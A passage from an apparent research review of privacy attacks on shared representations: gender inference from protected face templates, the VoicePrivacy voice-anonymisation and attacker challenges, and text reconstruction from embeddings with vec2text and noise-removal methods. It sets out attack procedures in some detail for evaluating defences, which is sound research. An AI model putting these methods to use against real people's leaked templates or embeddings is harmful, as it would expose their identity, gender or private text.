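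Osorio-Roig and colleagues suspected that these classifiers were the wrong test. Face recognition systems tend to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they share a gender, and the most similar strangers are usually of the same gender. A protected system has to preserve high similarities to keep recognising people. It can't do this only for photographs of the same person, because some strangers look almost as alike as two photographs of one person. So strangers who had a high similarity score before protection tend to have one afterwards too.

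To guess the gender behind an intercepted template, the attacker runs a set of labelled photographs, with equal numbers of men and women, through the protection method and compares the template with each result. In one version, the attacker averages the ten highest similarities to men and the ten highest to women, then picks the gender with the higher average.

Osorio-Roig and colleagues always took the attacker's photographs and the targets from different databases. Averaged over all pairings of databases, the attack recovered gender correctly about 80% of the time against PFRNet and 89% against PE-MIU. Its accuracy reached 94% in the best pairing. The gender of the single closest match was correct 75% of the time against PFRNet and 85% against PE-MIU.

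The lookalike attack's gain over ordinary classifiers was largest for PE-MIU. In one pairing, the best ordinary classifier reached 64% and the lookalike attack reached 91%. An ordinary classifier relies on each number having a fixed position, which the shuffling destroys. The lookalike attack uses the system's own comparison method, which realigns the blocks of every pair so that customers can still log in.

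The results for PFRNet were mixed. When the attacker's photographs came from CelebA, the dataset used to train PFRNet, an ordinary classifier reached 86% and the lookalike attack reached 73%. Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggest that PFRNet hides gender more effectively for people it was trained on, which makes those people less useful as lookalikes. Neither attack was always stronger, so a defender would have to try both.

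### Ten methods under the same attackers

Öztürk and colleagues compared ten earlier removal methods, two controls that use no gender or ethnicity labels, and their own method, TEMPER. All start from the same face codes, each a list of 512 numbers. The methods that need training used VGGFace2, a set of 3.1 million photographs of 8,631 people. The researchers measured gender leakage on 3,527 other people from the IJB-C dataset, and ethnicity leakage on 10,877 other people from RFW, which has about equal numbers of photographs of people from four ethnic groups.

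The attackers were four types of classifier trained on the finished templates of the VGGFace2 images: a neural network with four hidden layers, a linear classifier, a nearest-neighbour vote and a support vector machine, which can separate groups with curved boundaries. Leakage is the balanced accuracy of the most accurate attacker. Testing all four mattered because the neural network was the strongest attacker at only 127 of the 196 settings of the earlier methods.

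Without removal, gender leakage was 96.0%, ethnicity leakage was 90.0% (chance is 25%) and the true match rate (TMR) was 97.6%. The table shows gender leakage and match rates on IJB-C for some settings.

| Method and setting | Gender leakage | TMR |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| LEACE | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| SensitiveNets, five layers | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| PASS, lowest leakage | 91.0% | 77.1% |
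| DVPF, as its paper describes it | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| First 42 principal components (control) | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| First 22 principal components (control) | 58.4% | 82.3% |
| PE-MIU, blocks of 8 numbers | 54.9% | 87.9% |
| FaRM, five epochs | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| PE-MIU, blocks of 4 numbers | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| TEMPER, near chance | at most 52.5% | 82.4% |

#### Linear erasure left the main leak untouched

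LEACE lowered a linear attacker's accuracy from 65.1% to 48.0%, but the neural network's accuracy was 95.8% before and 96.0% after. The linear attacker was already weak before LEACE was applied, so LEACE removed a pattern that was not necessary for the strongest attacks. After 20 rounds of INLP, the other linear method, a linear attacker's accuracy was 49.5%, but leakage was still 95.8%.

PASS trains against several small neural networks instead of a linear classifier, but it also did much better against the linear attacker (52.1%) than against the strongest one (91.0%). It lowered TMR by 20 points.

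#### Shuffled blocks can be put back in order

The PE-MIU paper argued that nobody could recover the order of the blocks without an unprotected template of the same person. Öztürk and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only the public encoder and photographs of other people. The numbers in a face template are correlated in ways that don't depend on whose face it is, so the values in a block reveal its position.

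The attack first trains a small network to predict a block's position from its values. It then finds the most probable overall arrangement in which every block has a different position. Finally, it keeps swapping blocks as long as this makes the whole template look more like a typical unprotected code.

With eight blocks, as in the original design, the attack put more than 99.9% of blocks in the right place, and gender leakage was 95.6%. With 16 blocks, it recovered the exact block order in 89.4% of templates, and gender leakage was 91.1%, compared with 73.9% for the best attacker that did not restore the order.

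Smaller blocks resisted the attack because each one holds too few numbers to identify its position. But they also make strangers' templates look alike, since the system searches for the best alignment of every pair it compares. With blocks of four numbers, the average similarity between strangers rose from 0.003 to 0.865, and the system accepted only 64.7% of genuine pairs.

### When low leakage means a broken template

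Öztürk and colleagues trained PFRNet with ten different weights on its gender terms. Gender leakage was at least 92.9% at every weight that left the templates usable. At the largest usable weight, a linear attacker could recover gender more easily than from the original codes (84.8% compared with 65.1%).

At three times that weight, leakage fell to 53.5%, but the system could no longer tell people apart. The average similarity was 1.000 both for photographs of the same person and for photographs of different people, and the equal error rate was 50.2%. Öztürk and colleagues call this *representation collapse*. Any removal method can reach 50% leakage in this way, so a leakage figure is meaningful only alongside a match rate from the same templates.

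PFRNet had no public code, so Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt it from its paper. Errors in their version are unlikely to explain the leak, however, because Osorio-Roig and colleagues had recovered gender from templates that PFRNet's designers supplied.

Templates can be very similar without having collapsed. Öztürk and colleagues also trained a variant of their own method in which, at its strongest setting, the average similarity was 0.999 for the same person and 0.998 for strangers. The differences were tiny but consistent, and the equal error rate was 10.4%. A neural network given the templates without rescaling classified every face as male, for a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Another network, whose inputs had been rescaled so that each coordinate varied by a normal amount, reached 70.4% on the same templates. A defender who ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the templates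 no longer contained gender information.

The variant's training classifier also understated how much private information could be recovered, scoring no more than 51.8% while a new attacker scored at least 62.2%. One likely cause is that training penalised a different code from the one the system released. The encoder computed an average code $\mu$, and the training penalty applied to a noisy version, $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The released template was $\mu/\lVert\mu\rVert$, which has no noise and always has length 1.

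If the size of the noise is fixed, each coordinate $j$ of the noisy code adds at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_j)}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

bits to the limit on what the noisy code can reveal about gender. When the variance of $\mu_j$ equals that of the noise, this is 0.5 bits. If the encoder makes $\mu$ ten times smaller, it drops to about 0.007 bits. But dividing by the length undoes the shrinking, so the released template stays exactly the same. Training could therefore reduce the penalty without removing any gender information from what the attacker sees. TEMPER avoids this by applying the penalty to the released template.

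### Keeping fewer numbers

The two controls only shorten the template, without using any information about gender or ethnicity. One keeps the first few principal components, and the other keeps a few of the 512 numbers, chosen at random.

Keeping only 22 principal components reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, with a true match rate (TMR) of 82.3%. Öztürk and colleagues compared this control with ten purpose-built methods, and it had a higher TMR than at least seven of them at every leakage level compared except near chance.

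The controls show that the labels contributed little in the methods that delete part of the template. IVE deletes the numbers that best predict gender. Multi-IVE deletes the principal components that best predict it, but can exempt the first five from deletion.

| Template | Gender leakage | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 numbers left by IVE | 59.2% | 5.7% |
| 22 numbers chosen at random | 60.6% | 5.3% |
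| First 22 principal components | 58.4% | 5.0% |
| 42 components left by Multi-IVE, first five protected | 54.4% | 9.1% |
| First 10 principal components | 54.7% | 8.8% |

The numbers that IVE selected were hardly better than a random choice. Most of IVE's apparent success came from having fewer numbers in the template.

The controls also suggest that this works because the attackers need many directions together to infer gender, while a few are enough to distinguish most people. With 128 principal components, gender leakage was still 93.4%, and the TMR was almost as high as with the full code. With 22, leakage had fallen by 35 points and the TMR by 15.

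#### What TEMPER adds

TEMPER uses gender labels to adjust the same principal components. Shortening the template to 22 numbers reduced leakage to 58.4%, and training reduced it further to 52.2%, so more than 80% of the reduction came from the shortening. Training contributed more at 128 numbers, where it reduced leakage from 93.4% to between 58.0% and 72.0%, depending on the privacy weight. At 256 numbers, training had almost no effect, and leakage was at least 95.5% at every weight.

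Labels made the most difference when leakage was near chance. To bring gender leakage below 52.5% by shortening alone, Öztürk and colleagues had to cut the template to its first four components, which gave an equal error rate of 17.8%. TEMPER's equal error rate was at most 8.5% at every gender setting. Near chance, TEMPER kept a TMR of 82.4%, compared with 76.7% for FaRM, the best earlier method.

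Part of this advantage comes from the training term that preserves the similarity between photographs of the same person. In a simplified version of TEMPER, adding the term raised the TMR from 70.9% to 84.0% and slightly lowered leakage. For ethnicity, it raised the TMR from 41.0% to 83.9%.

Using a simple linear map also seems to matter. An earlier version of the study, *Variational Latent Entropy Estimation Disentanglement*, used a split autoencoder with several nonlinear layers and did not start from principal components. At its strongest setting, a deep classifier still predicted gender with 73.3% plain accuracy, compared with 63.0% for always guessing the majority gender, and the TMR had fallen to 4.9%.

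### How far the best result holds

A TMR of 82.4% means the system rejects 17.6% of genuine comparisons, or about one in six, compared with 2.4% without removal. At a milder setting, where gender leakage was 57.0%, the system rejected 7.8% of genuine comparisons for women and 4.5% for men, which is still enough for customers to notice.

Match rates also depend on the photographs. FaRM's match rate was 76.7% on IJB-C but 15.8% on RFW. IJB-C templates average several photographs of a person when available, while each RFW template comes from a single photograph. The RFW figure is also less precise, because only 12 pairs of strangers determine its threshold. Still, the IJB-C figure may not hold for a bank that compares single selfies.

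An attacker that scores near chance can still be recovering some information about the attribute. To find out how high the best attacker would score by luck, Öztürk and colleagues shuffled the gender or ethnicity labels between people 1,000 times. Only four of TEMPER's 69 settings, two for gender and two for ethnicity, were indistinguishable from chance. The rest leaked a detectable amount, though sometimes a very small one.

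#### Attackers with more suitable training data

The attackers in the main comparison were trained on VGGFace2 but tested on photographs from other collections, so some of their errors could have come from the change of data rather than from the removal. To check this, Öztürk and colleagues trained new attackers on half of the people in the test set and tested them on the other half. Ethnicity leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4% at one TEMPER setting, and it was above the near-chance limit of 27.5% at every TEMPER setting they checked this way.

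The templates had not changed, so they had contained the ethnicity information all along. The stronger attacker is also realistic, because a bank has plenty of photographs taken with its own app, and an outsider can collect similar ones by running the app on volunteers.

The ethnicity labels also add uncertainty. The researchers assigned these labels to VGGFace2 and IJB-C themselves, using four broad groups and counting Middle Eastern and Hispanic people as Caucasian. According to the earlier version of the study, if such labels don't match the groupings in the codes, an attacker may fail because of the labels and not because of the removal. A low ethnicity score is therefore weaker evidence of privacy than a low gender score.

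#### People the attacker has already labelled

People in the attacker's labelled set remain exposed even where removal works. At one TEMPER setting, the neural network attacker inferred gender with 88.7% accuracy for people in its training data and 51.7% balanced accuracy for new people. The network could learn to recognise the people it had seen without finding any general difference between men and women.

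An attacker can match a stolen template to a labelled one of the same person as often as the system recognises that person, so any improvement in the system's match rate also makes this attack more reliable.

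## Attack competitions on anonymised voices

In principle, hiding a speaker's identity should be easier than hiding gender in a face template. A voice assistant only needs to know what someone said, so its task does not depend on the speaker's identity, whereas the bank needs a face code that identifies its customers. Since 2020, speech researchers have run the VoicePrivacy challenges, in which teams build systems that disguise a voice but keep the words intelligible. Other teams have since competed to break those systems.

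### Replacing the voice

Most of these systems begin by splitting a recording into three parts:

1. *Content features* describe what the person says. They usually come from an inner layer of a speech recogniser.
2. *Prosody* is how the person says it, including pitch, loudness and timing.
3. A *speaker vector* describes whose voice it is.

The system replaces the speaker vector, which is the private part, with that of a *pseudo-speaker*, which need not match any real person. A synthesiser then combines the new vector with the public part, the content features and prosody, to produce a new recording. The attacker gets this recording instead of a code, but any trace of the original speaker in the public part can pass through the synthesiser into it.

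B1, a reference system in the third challenge, finds the 200 voices least similar to the speaker's in a pool of other people. It picks 100 of them at random and uses their average as the new speaker vector.

### How the attacker prepares

The challenges now assume a semi-informed attacker, who has the anonymisation system but does not know which pseudo-speaker it chose for a recording. Tomashenko and colleagues described the third challenge in January 2026.

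1. The attacker has some recordings of each person they want to find and runs them through the anonymisation system.
2. The attacker also anonymises 104,014 recordings of 921 other people and trains a speaker recogniser on the results. The recogniser learns which traces of a speaker survive this particular disguise.
3. The recogniser turns each recording into a vector. The attacker averages the vectors for each person.
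4. The attacker compares this average with the vector of an anonymous recording and answers "same speaker" if the two are similar enough.

The test has 997 pairs from the same speaker and 20,653 from different speakers. The measure is the equal error rate (EER), which is higher when protection is better. The system must anonymise each recording separately, so that two recordings of one person do not share an altered voice that nobody else has.

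### Adversarial training and unfamiliar speakers

Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) gave an early warning in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*. They considered a phone that encodes speech and sends the codes, rather than the recording, to a server that turns them into text. To hide the speaker's identity, they used gradient reversal against an adversary trained to recognise 251 people. They then tested how well a classifier could name those people from new recordings, and how well a separate attacker could match recordings of people the adversary had not been trained on.

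| Code | Known speakers named correctly | EER, new speakers | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound features | 93.1% | 5.7% | not applicable |
| Encoder without an adversary | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Adversary with weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Adversary with weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

On the first test, adversarial training appeared to remove almost all of the speaker's identity. But the EER for new speakers fell, so the attacker got slightly better at matching them. Most of the protection came from training the encoder to transcribe speech, which had already raised the EER from 5.7% to 23.1%.

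Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too small or trained on too few speakers, and that it never learned to compare two recordings. The tests also used different attackers. The first test froze the encoder and trained the adversary for a few more rounds, while the second trained a new recogniser on far more speech. Some of the gap may therefore come from the weak attacker in the first test rather than from the change of speakers.

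*Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski et al., 2026) concluded that adversarial training did not improve the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, at least with the settings tried. Its system for the 2026 challenge had a word error rate of only 2.5%, with an EER between 10% and 20%. Adding a speaker classifier with gradient reversal raised the word error rate to at least 60%, even though the new term made up less than a tenth of the training loss.

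### Speaker identity in the content features

Replacing the speaker vector anonymises a voice only if the rest of the representation does not identify the speaker. *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?* (Champion, Jouvet and Larcher, 2022) cites an earlier test of the content features in the challenge's reference system. A classifier given only these features identified the speaker among 921 people with 96.8% accuracy.

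Champion and colleagues tried to remove the speaker's identity with vector quantisation, which replaces each vector in the recogniser's representation with one from a short list. The short list leaves little room for anything except the sounds the recogniser needs to tell words apart. They tested the method on the LibriSpeech and VCTK speech collections against an attacker trained on the anonymised speech.

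| Content features | EER, LibriSpeech | Word errors | EER, VCTK | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not quantised | 7.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| List of 48 entries | 17.5% | 4.5% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| List of 48 entries, with noise added to the pitch | 23.4% | 4.6% | 40.8% | 10.3% |

Quantisation more than doubled the EER and increased word errors modestly. With a simpler recogniser, word errors increased much more. Quantising with a list of 64 entries raised the EER on VCTK from 10.8% to 30.0%, but it also raised the word error rate from 19.1% to 29.1%.

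Quantising speech to a short list of entries doesn't guarantee privacy. One choice among 48 entries carries at most 5.6 bits, but the system makes about 50 choices a second, so ten seconds of speech could carry up to about 2,800 bits. Telling 921 people apart takes only about ten bits. Quantisation therefore hides the speaker only if the system is trained to use those bits to encode the words.

The same system also looked much safer on VCTK than on LibriSpeech. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, and Champion and colleagues point out that a reader's recordings are easier to match because they come from long sessions and so vary little.

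### The third challenge

In 2024, 13 teams submitted 36 systems to the third VoicePrivacy Challenge. The systems had to preserve the speaker's emotional tone as well as the words. The organisers measured emotional tone by how accurately a classifier recognised four emotions in the anonymised recordings, where chance is 25%. The table shows some of the results that Tomashenko and colleagues report.

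| System | Method | EER | Emotion accuracy | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original recordings | 4.6% | 71.1% | 1.9% |
| B1 | New speaker vector, original content features and pitch | 6.1% | 42.8% | 2.9% |
| B5 | Quantised content features, original pitch | 34.3% | 38.2% | 4.4% |
| T12-5 | B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.8% | 37.6% | 4.4% |
| T25-1 | Quantised content features, style from another speaker | 42.1% | 49.0% | 4.4% |
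| T10-2 | Separate codes for content, speaker and emotion | 40.4% | 60.8% | 3.2% |
| T8-1 | Transcribes the speech and reads the text aloud | 49.5% | 30.6% | 3.8% |
| T8-2 | Replaces each moment of sound with similar sounds from another person | 6.9% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| T8-5 | Chooses T8-1 or T8-2 at random for each recording | 41.3% | 47.1% | 3.2% |

B1 changes the voice, but its EER is barely higher than that of the original recordings. This would be expected if the content features it keeps identify the speaker. B5, which follows Champion's design, has a much higher EER.

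T8-1 has the highest EER because it keeps almost nothing of the original speech except the words, but it also loses nearly all of the emotion. T8-2 preserves emotion better but has a lower EER. T8-5 mixes the two systems.

The EER of 41.3% for T8-5 seems to overstate how well the system protects speakers. Judging by its emotion accuracy, T8-5 appears to use the weaker of its two methods for about 60% of recordings. (The challenge paper gives the shares the other way round, which does not fit the scores.) An attacker who could tell which method produced each recording could match the weakly protected 60% with an error rate of 6.9% and guess on the rest, for an overall EER of about 24%. The organisers' attacker, which used a single recogniser trained on recordings from both methods, did much worse.

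T10-2 had the best emotion accuracy of any system with an EER of at least 40%, but its EER is doubtful for another reason. Each team anonymised the recordings that the organisers used to train the attacker. The T10 team did not follow the rule for this anonymisation, and Tomashenko and colleagues warn that this may have weakened the attacker.

### Eleven teams of attackers

*The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (Panariello, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) explains that high EERs can simply mean that the attacker learned badly. The VoicePrivacy organisers therefore held a competition for attackers, and *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

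The organisers chose seven anonymisation systems: the three best reference systems (B3, B4 and B5) and four team entries from 2024 (T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1). All four entries had an EER above 40%. Attackers received the anonymised recordings, original and anonymised recordings of the people they had to find, original and anonymised training data, a description of each system, and its software if available. They had to score how likely each pair of recordings was to come from the same speaker.

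Eleven of the 41 registered teams made a total of 55 submissions. The best attack on each system lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its original value.

One team had the best attack on six of the seven systems. It took a speaker recogniser that already worked well on ordinary speech, added a small number of weights, and trained them on the anonymised recordings. The organisers had trained their attacker from scratch. Another team had the best attack on the remaining system, T8-5. It trained one part of its recogniser on a mixture of datasets and used anonymised speech to train the part that compares recordings. Neither team needed secret information about the systems.

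The organisers concluded that earlier tests had overestimated the protection, but that the best systems still gave "moderate protection", with an EER above 25%. An EER of 25% is far from both the 4.6% of unprotected recordings and the 50% that perfect anonymisation would give.

The January 2026 account gives the four entries' EERs after the attacks as 20% or more in one place and below 20% in another. The first must be right, because the entries started above 40% and no attack lowered an EER by more than 18 points, so none can have fallen below about 22%.

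The systems also ranked differently under the stronger attacks. Testing against a weak attacker can therefore mislead a buyer about which of two systems protects better, as well as about how much protection each gives.

The competition's main advantage over the laboratory tests described earlier was that the people who designed the defence did not choose the attack. The organisers ranked teams by how much they lowered the EER, so each team had a reason to look for weaknesses. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines a system's privacy as the lowest error rate among all attackers, so a new attack can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

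### The 2026 challenge

The next VoicePrivacy Challenge began in March 2026 with a stronger standard attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's recogniser, which builds on a model trained on 94,000 hours of ordinary speech. The organisers then trained it on about 9,000 hours of speech with converted voices, and finally on the output of the system under attack. They published its results on three of the reference systems used in the attacker challenge.

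| Reference system | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% |

B4 looked safer than B3 in 2024 but less safe in 2026. The two columns are not fully comparable because the 2026 test also includes pairs of one man and one woman. These pairs are easier to tell apart if the anonymised voices keep traces of gender, so some of the drop may come from the new pairs rather than the better attacker.

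Even these lower figures may be too high. After the teams submitted their entries, the organisers corrected an error in how the evaluation software scaled the speaker vectors and updated the list of pairs. Schneider and colleagues report that these changes lowered English EERs by about 2.5 points on average, and that the final rankings use the corrected figures.

### What survives a new voice

#### Pitch and timing

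Pitch is one feature that can reveal a speaker's identity after anonymisation. In Champion and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to the pitch raised the EER on VCTK from 28.0% to 40.8%. In the third challenge, smoothing the pitch in B5 raised the EER from 34.3% to 42.8%. But when the same team added noise to the smoothed pitch, the EER fell to 33.1%. Extra noise should not make a speaker easier to identify, so the attacker's training may have affected these scores as much as the pitch did.

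Timing can also help identify a speaker, because people differ in how fast they speak and how long they hold particular sounds. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi, 2025) presents attacks that use only these patterns. One uses the average duration of each type of sound. A stronger one learns from the duration of every sound in the recording, taking its context into account.

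Some systems preserve this information. B3, for example, multiplies the pitch and loudness of every sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, but gives the synthesiser the original durations. An attacker who measures only the rhythm of the speech would find it unchanged.

The multilingual part of the 2026 challenge shows how much prosody can matter. Miao and colleagues compared two similar reference systems, BM2 and BM3, which transcribe speech and synthesise it again. BM2 uses pitch, loudness and timing derived from the original recording, while BM3 predicts them from the text.

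| Language | EER with BM2 | EER with BM3 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 16.6% | 46.5% |
| Spanish | 10.0% | 45.7% |
| German | 12.1% | 47.3% |
| English | 8.5% | 22.7% |

Dropping the original prosody gave nearly complete protection in three languages and reduced the average word error rate from 31.0% to 22.0%. But emotion recognition accuracy fell to 24.8%, no better than guessing. Listeners recognise emotion partly from the same pitch and timing that help an attacker recognise the speaker, so a system that must preserve emotion can't simply discard them.

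The EER for English remained low even without the original prosody. One possible reason is that the attacker was trained on English speech with converted voices. Another is that the recordings are audiobooks, so two passages by the same reader may come from the same book and share names and vocabulary.

#### The words themselves

Even a perfect disguise of the voice doesn't change the speaker's choice of words, so an attacker can still try to identify the speaker from the text. One team in the attacker challenge trained its attack on text alone, although its entry broke the rules by using an undeclared language model.

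A single sentence rarely reveals much about who wrote or spoke it, but a phone call or an interview contains many. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether these sentences together can identify a speaker in recorded telephone conversations. They transcribed one side of each call and had a synthesiser read it in a different voice, which defeated an attacker who compared voices. But an attacker who compared only the transcripts, using a model trained on Reddit posts to recognise authors by their style, could still match speakers. This attacker became more accurate with more of each person's utterances.

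In the test, all the same-speaker pairs were conversations on different topics, and all the different-speaker pairs were on the same topic. This made it hard to match speakers by topic, so the attacker had to rely on habits such as favourite phrases and sentence structure.

Aggazzotti and colleagues hid these habits by having language models paraphrase the transcripts before synthesis, which brought the text attacker close to chance. Rewriting stretches of conversation worked better than rewriting each utterance separately, because a person's style also shows in how they divide up what they say. A small model that can run on the user's own computer worked almost as well as a large commercial one, which matters because sending private transcripts to a company would expose them in a new way.

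Paraphrasing lost some meaning. On a scale where identical transcripts score 1, the rewritten ones scored between 0.58 and 0.74. The large commercial model also shortened the average utterance from 9.4 to 5.6 word pieces. The attacker in this study had never seen paraphrased speech. One who trained on their own paraphrased examples might do better, as attackers did when they trained on disguised voices.

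### What an equal error rate leaves out

At an EER of 25%, an attacker given the pairs in the third challenge would accept 748 of the 997 same-speaker pairs, but also 5,163 of the 20,653 different-speaker pairs. Only about one in eight accepted pairs would be a correct match, so an EER of 25% does not mean that the attacker identifies 75% of speakers.

A real attacker could set a stricter threshold and act only on the most certain matches. Two systems with the same EER can differ greatly in how many speakers this exposes. *VoxGuard* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how many speakers an attacker can identify with very few false matches, since even a small number of confident identifications is a serious breach.

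Averages also hide differences between groups. In the third challenge, system T17 had an EER of 34.1% for women but 20.3% for men, while T33-2 had 23.9% for women and 37.0% for men. Both look acceptable on average, but each protects one group much less than the other.

*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applied another measure to systems from the third challenge and found weaknesses in individual systems that the EER had not shown. Similarity rank disclosure uses the true speaker's position in a list of people ranked by similarity to the recording to calculate how much that position reduces the uncertainty about who is speaking.

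*Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025), a separate evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, found that all five systems it tested from a government research programme leaked identity. Against the weakest system, the attacker's top 50 candidates included the true speaker 45% of the time. Against the best system, the attacker did only slightly better than random guessing, but the difference was statistically significant.

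The recordings also limit what the competitions can show. The English privacy tests use clean audiobook speech, with only 29 people for the attacker to find. They do not cover noisy phone calls, children, people with speech disorders, or conversations where speakers interrupt each other. The organisers also give the attacker one anonymised recording at a time, whereas a company running a voice assistant could combine hundreds from the same account.

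These attackers try to recover only the speaker's identity. A system could do well in the competition and still reveal a speaker's age, accent or illness. Since 2024, the rules have also required the disguised voice to reveal whether the speaker is sad or angry.

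## Attempts to rebuild the original input from shared codes

The attackers in the voice competitions tried to recover only the speaker's identity. An attacker can instead try to rebuild the whole input, such as the photograph or sentence that was encoded, and then search the result for anything of interest.

A defence can stop one of these attacks without stopping the other. If a face code is independent of gender, an attacker cannot use it to tell whether the face is a man's or a woman's. But the rebuilt face may still have the right age, skin colour and scars. Conversely, the one-bit code described earlier reveals gender but is far too short to rebuild a face from.

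Attribute inference requires faces labelled with the private attribute, but an attacker who wants to rebuild faces needs only unlabelled photographs and a way to run the encoder, because each photograph serves as the training target for its own code. The attacker also doesn't have to decide in advance which private fact to look for.

Song and Raghunathan's *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) gave early evidence that one defence can affect inversion and attribute inference very differently. Their inversion attack on sentence codes recovered 50% to 70% of the words, though not their order. Their attribute inference attack identified a sentence's author among hundreds of candidates, and with 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author it was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods based on writing style. Training the encoder against an adversary reduced the success of attribute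 inference by 80% but that of inversion by only 30%, with a minor loss of usefulness. Testing only attribute inference would therefore have missed most of the remaining leak.

### Rebuilding text by guessing and correcting

Later attacks recover whole sentences in order. The best-known method, vec2text, dates from 2023 and works like this:

1. The attacker encodes millions of ordinary texts and trains a language model to turn a code back into text.
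2. Given a stolen code, the model writes a first guess.
3. The attacker runs the guess through the same encoder.
4. A second model receives the stolen code, the guess's code, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the guess's code stops getting closer to the stolen one.

For example, the true text might be "What are the symptoms of asthma?" and the first guess "What are the treatments for asthma?" Their codes will be close but not equal. The second model has learned from many such pairs how to revise the guess based on the difference between the codes.

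In its original tests, vec2text exactly recovered up to 92% of 32-token texts (a token is a word or part of one). *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* applied it to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to an older public one, GTR-base. The study used 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. The attacker needed only a stolen code and the ability to run the encoder on other texts, which any paying customer of the two companies can do. Training the attack's two models for the OpenAI encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

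The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
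| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts were chatbot instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not patient records. Many followed stock patterns, which probably made them easier to guess, so clinical notes might be harder to recover. The study also trained each attack only once, and a second run could give somewhat different figures. Even without that uncertainty, the sample of 800 gives the 47.4% figure a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

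Other limits suggest that the figures are too low. The attack made at most five corrections and kept only one guess at a time, so a more extensive search might have recovered more. The study also tried no other method.

Exact recovery is also a strict test of whether private information has leaked, because a guess that gets a diagnosis right but a preposition wrong counts as a failure. Looser measures of similarity give a high score to a guess that names the wrong disease in an otherwise perfect sentence, even though it doesn't disclose the diagnosis. The study's measure of similarity in meaning was above 87 out of 100 for all the prose, but the study did not check how often names, numbers or other sensitive details were right. The exact matches are therefore the firmest evidence, because they disclose everything the text says.

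### Removing noise from text codes

One defence is to add a little random noise to every code. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate hardly affects search but makes vec2text much less accurate. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why and shows how an attacker can get around the noise.

The noise disrupts the comparison between codes. The stolen code contains noise, and so does the guess's code, because the attacker can only use the protected encoder. As the guess improves, a growing share of the remaining difference between the codes comes from noise, so the second model ends up correcting for noise unrelated to the text.

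The remedy is to clean up both codes before comparing them. An attacker could easily train a network to do this if they had pairs of noisy and clean codes, but the protected encoder never releases a clean one. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, makes the clean codes unnecessary. Let $z$ be the clean code, $\varepsilon$ the noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates, and $y=z+\varepsilon$ the released code. The network adds a correction $r(y)$, so its average squared error is

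$$\mathbb{E}\|y+r(y)-z\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|r(y)\|^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\cdot r(y)]+d\sigma^2.$$

The middle term contains the unknown noise, but for Gaussian noise, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\cdot r(y)]$ equals $\sigma^2$ times the average *divergence* of $r$. The divergence is the sum of the rates at which each coordinate of the correction $r(y)$ changes with the matching coordinate of $y$. The attacker can compute this value from noisy codes alone.

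A single coordinate shows how this works. Say its clean values have mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and the correction shrinks the released value by a fraction $c$, so that $r(y)=-cy$. The part of the error that depends on $c$ is

$$c^2(s^2+\sigma^2)-2c\sigma^2,$$

which is smallest when $c=\sigma^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. The attacker can measure $s^2+\sigma^2$, since it is the variance of the noisy values, and can estimate $\sigma$ to within about 1% by encoding the same text ten times. Where clean values hardly vary, nearly all the variation is noise, and the correction removes it. Where they vary a lot, it leaves the value almost unchanged. A neural network can do the same for more complicated patterns than single coordinates.

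The attack trains this network first, then trains the text models on the cleaned codes and adjusts the cleaning to keep the information the text models use. The next table compares this attack with the standard one. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words match the original, while word overlap counts matching words regardless of order. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Codes and attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, word overlap | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, word overlap |
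|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, standard attack | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Noise, attack trained on clean codes | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
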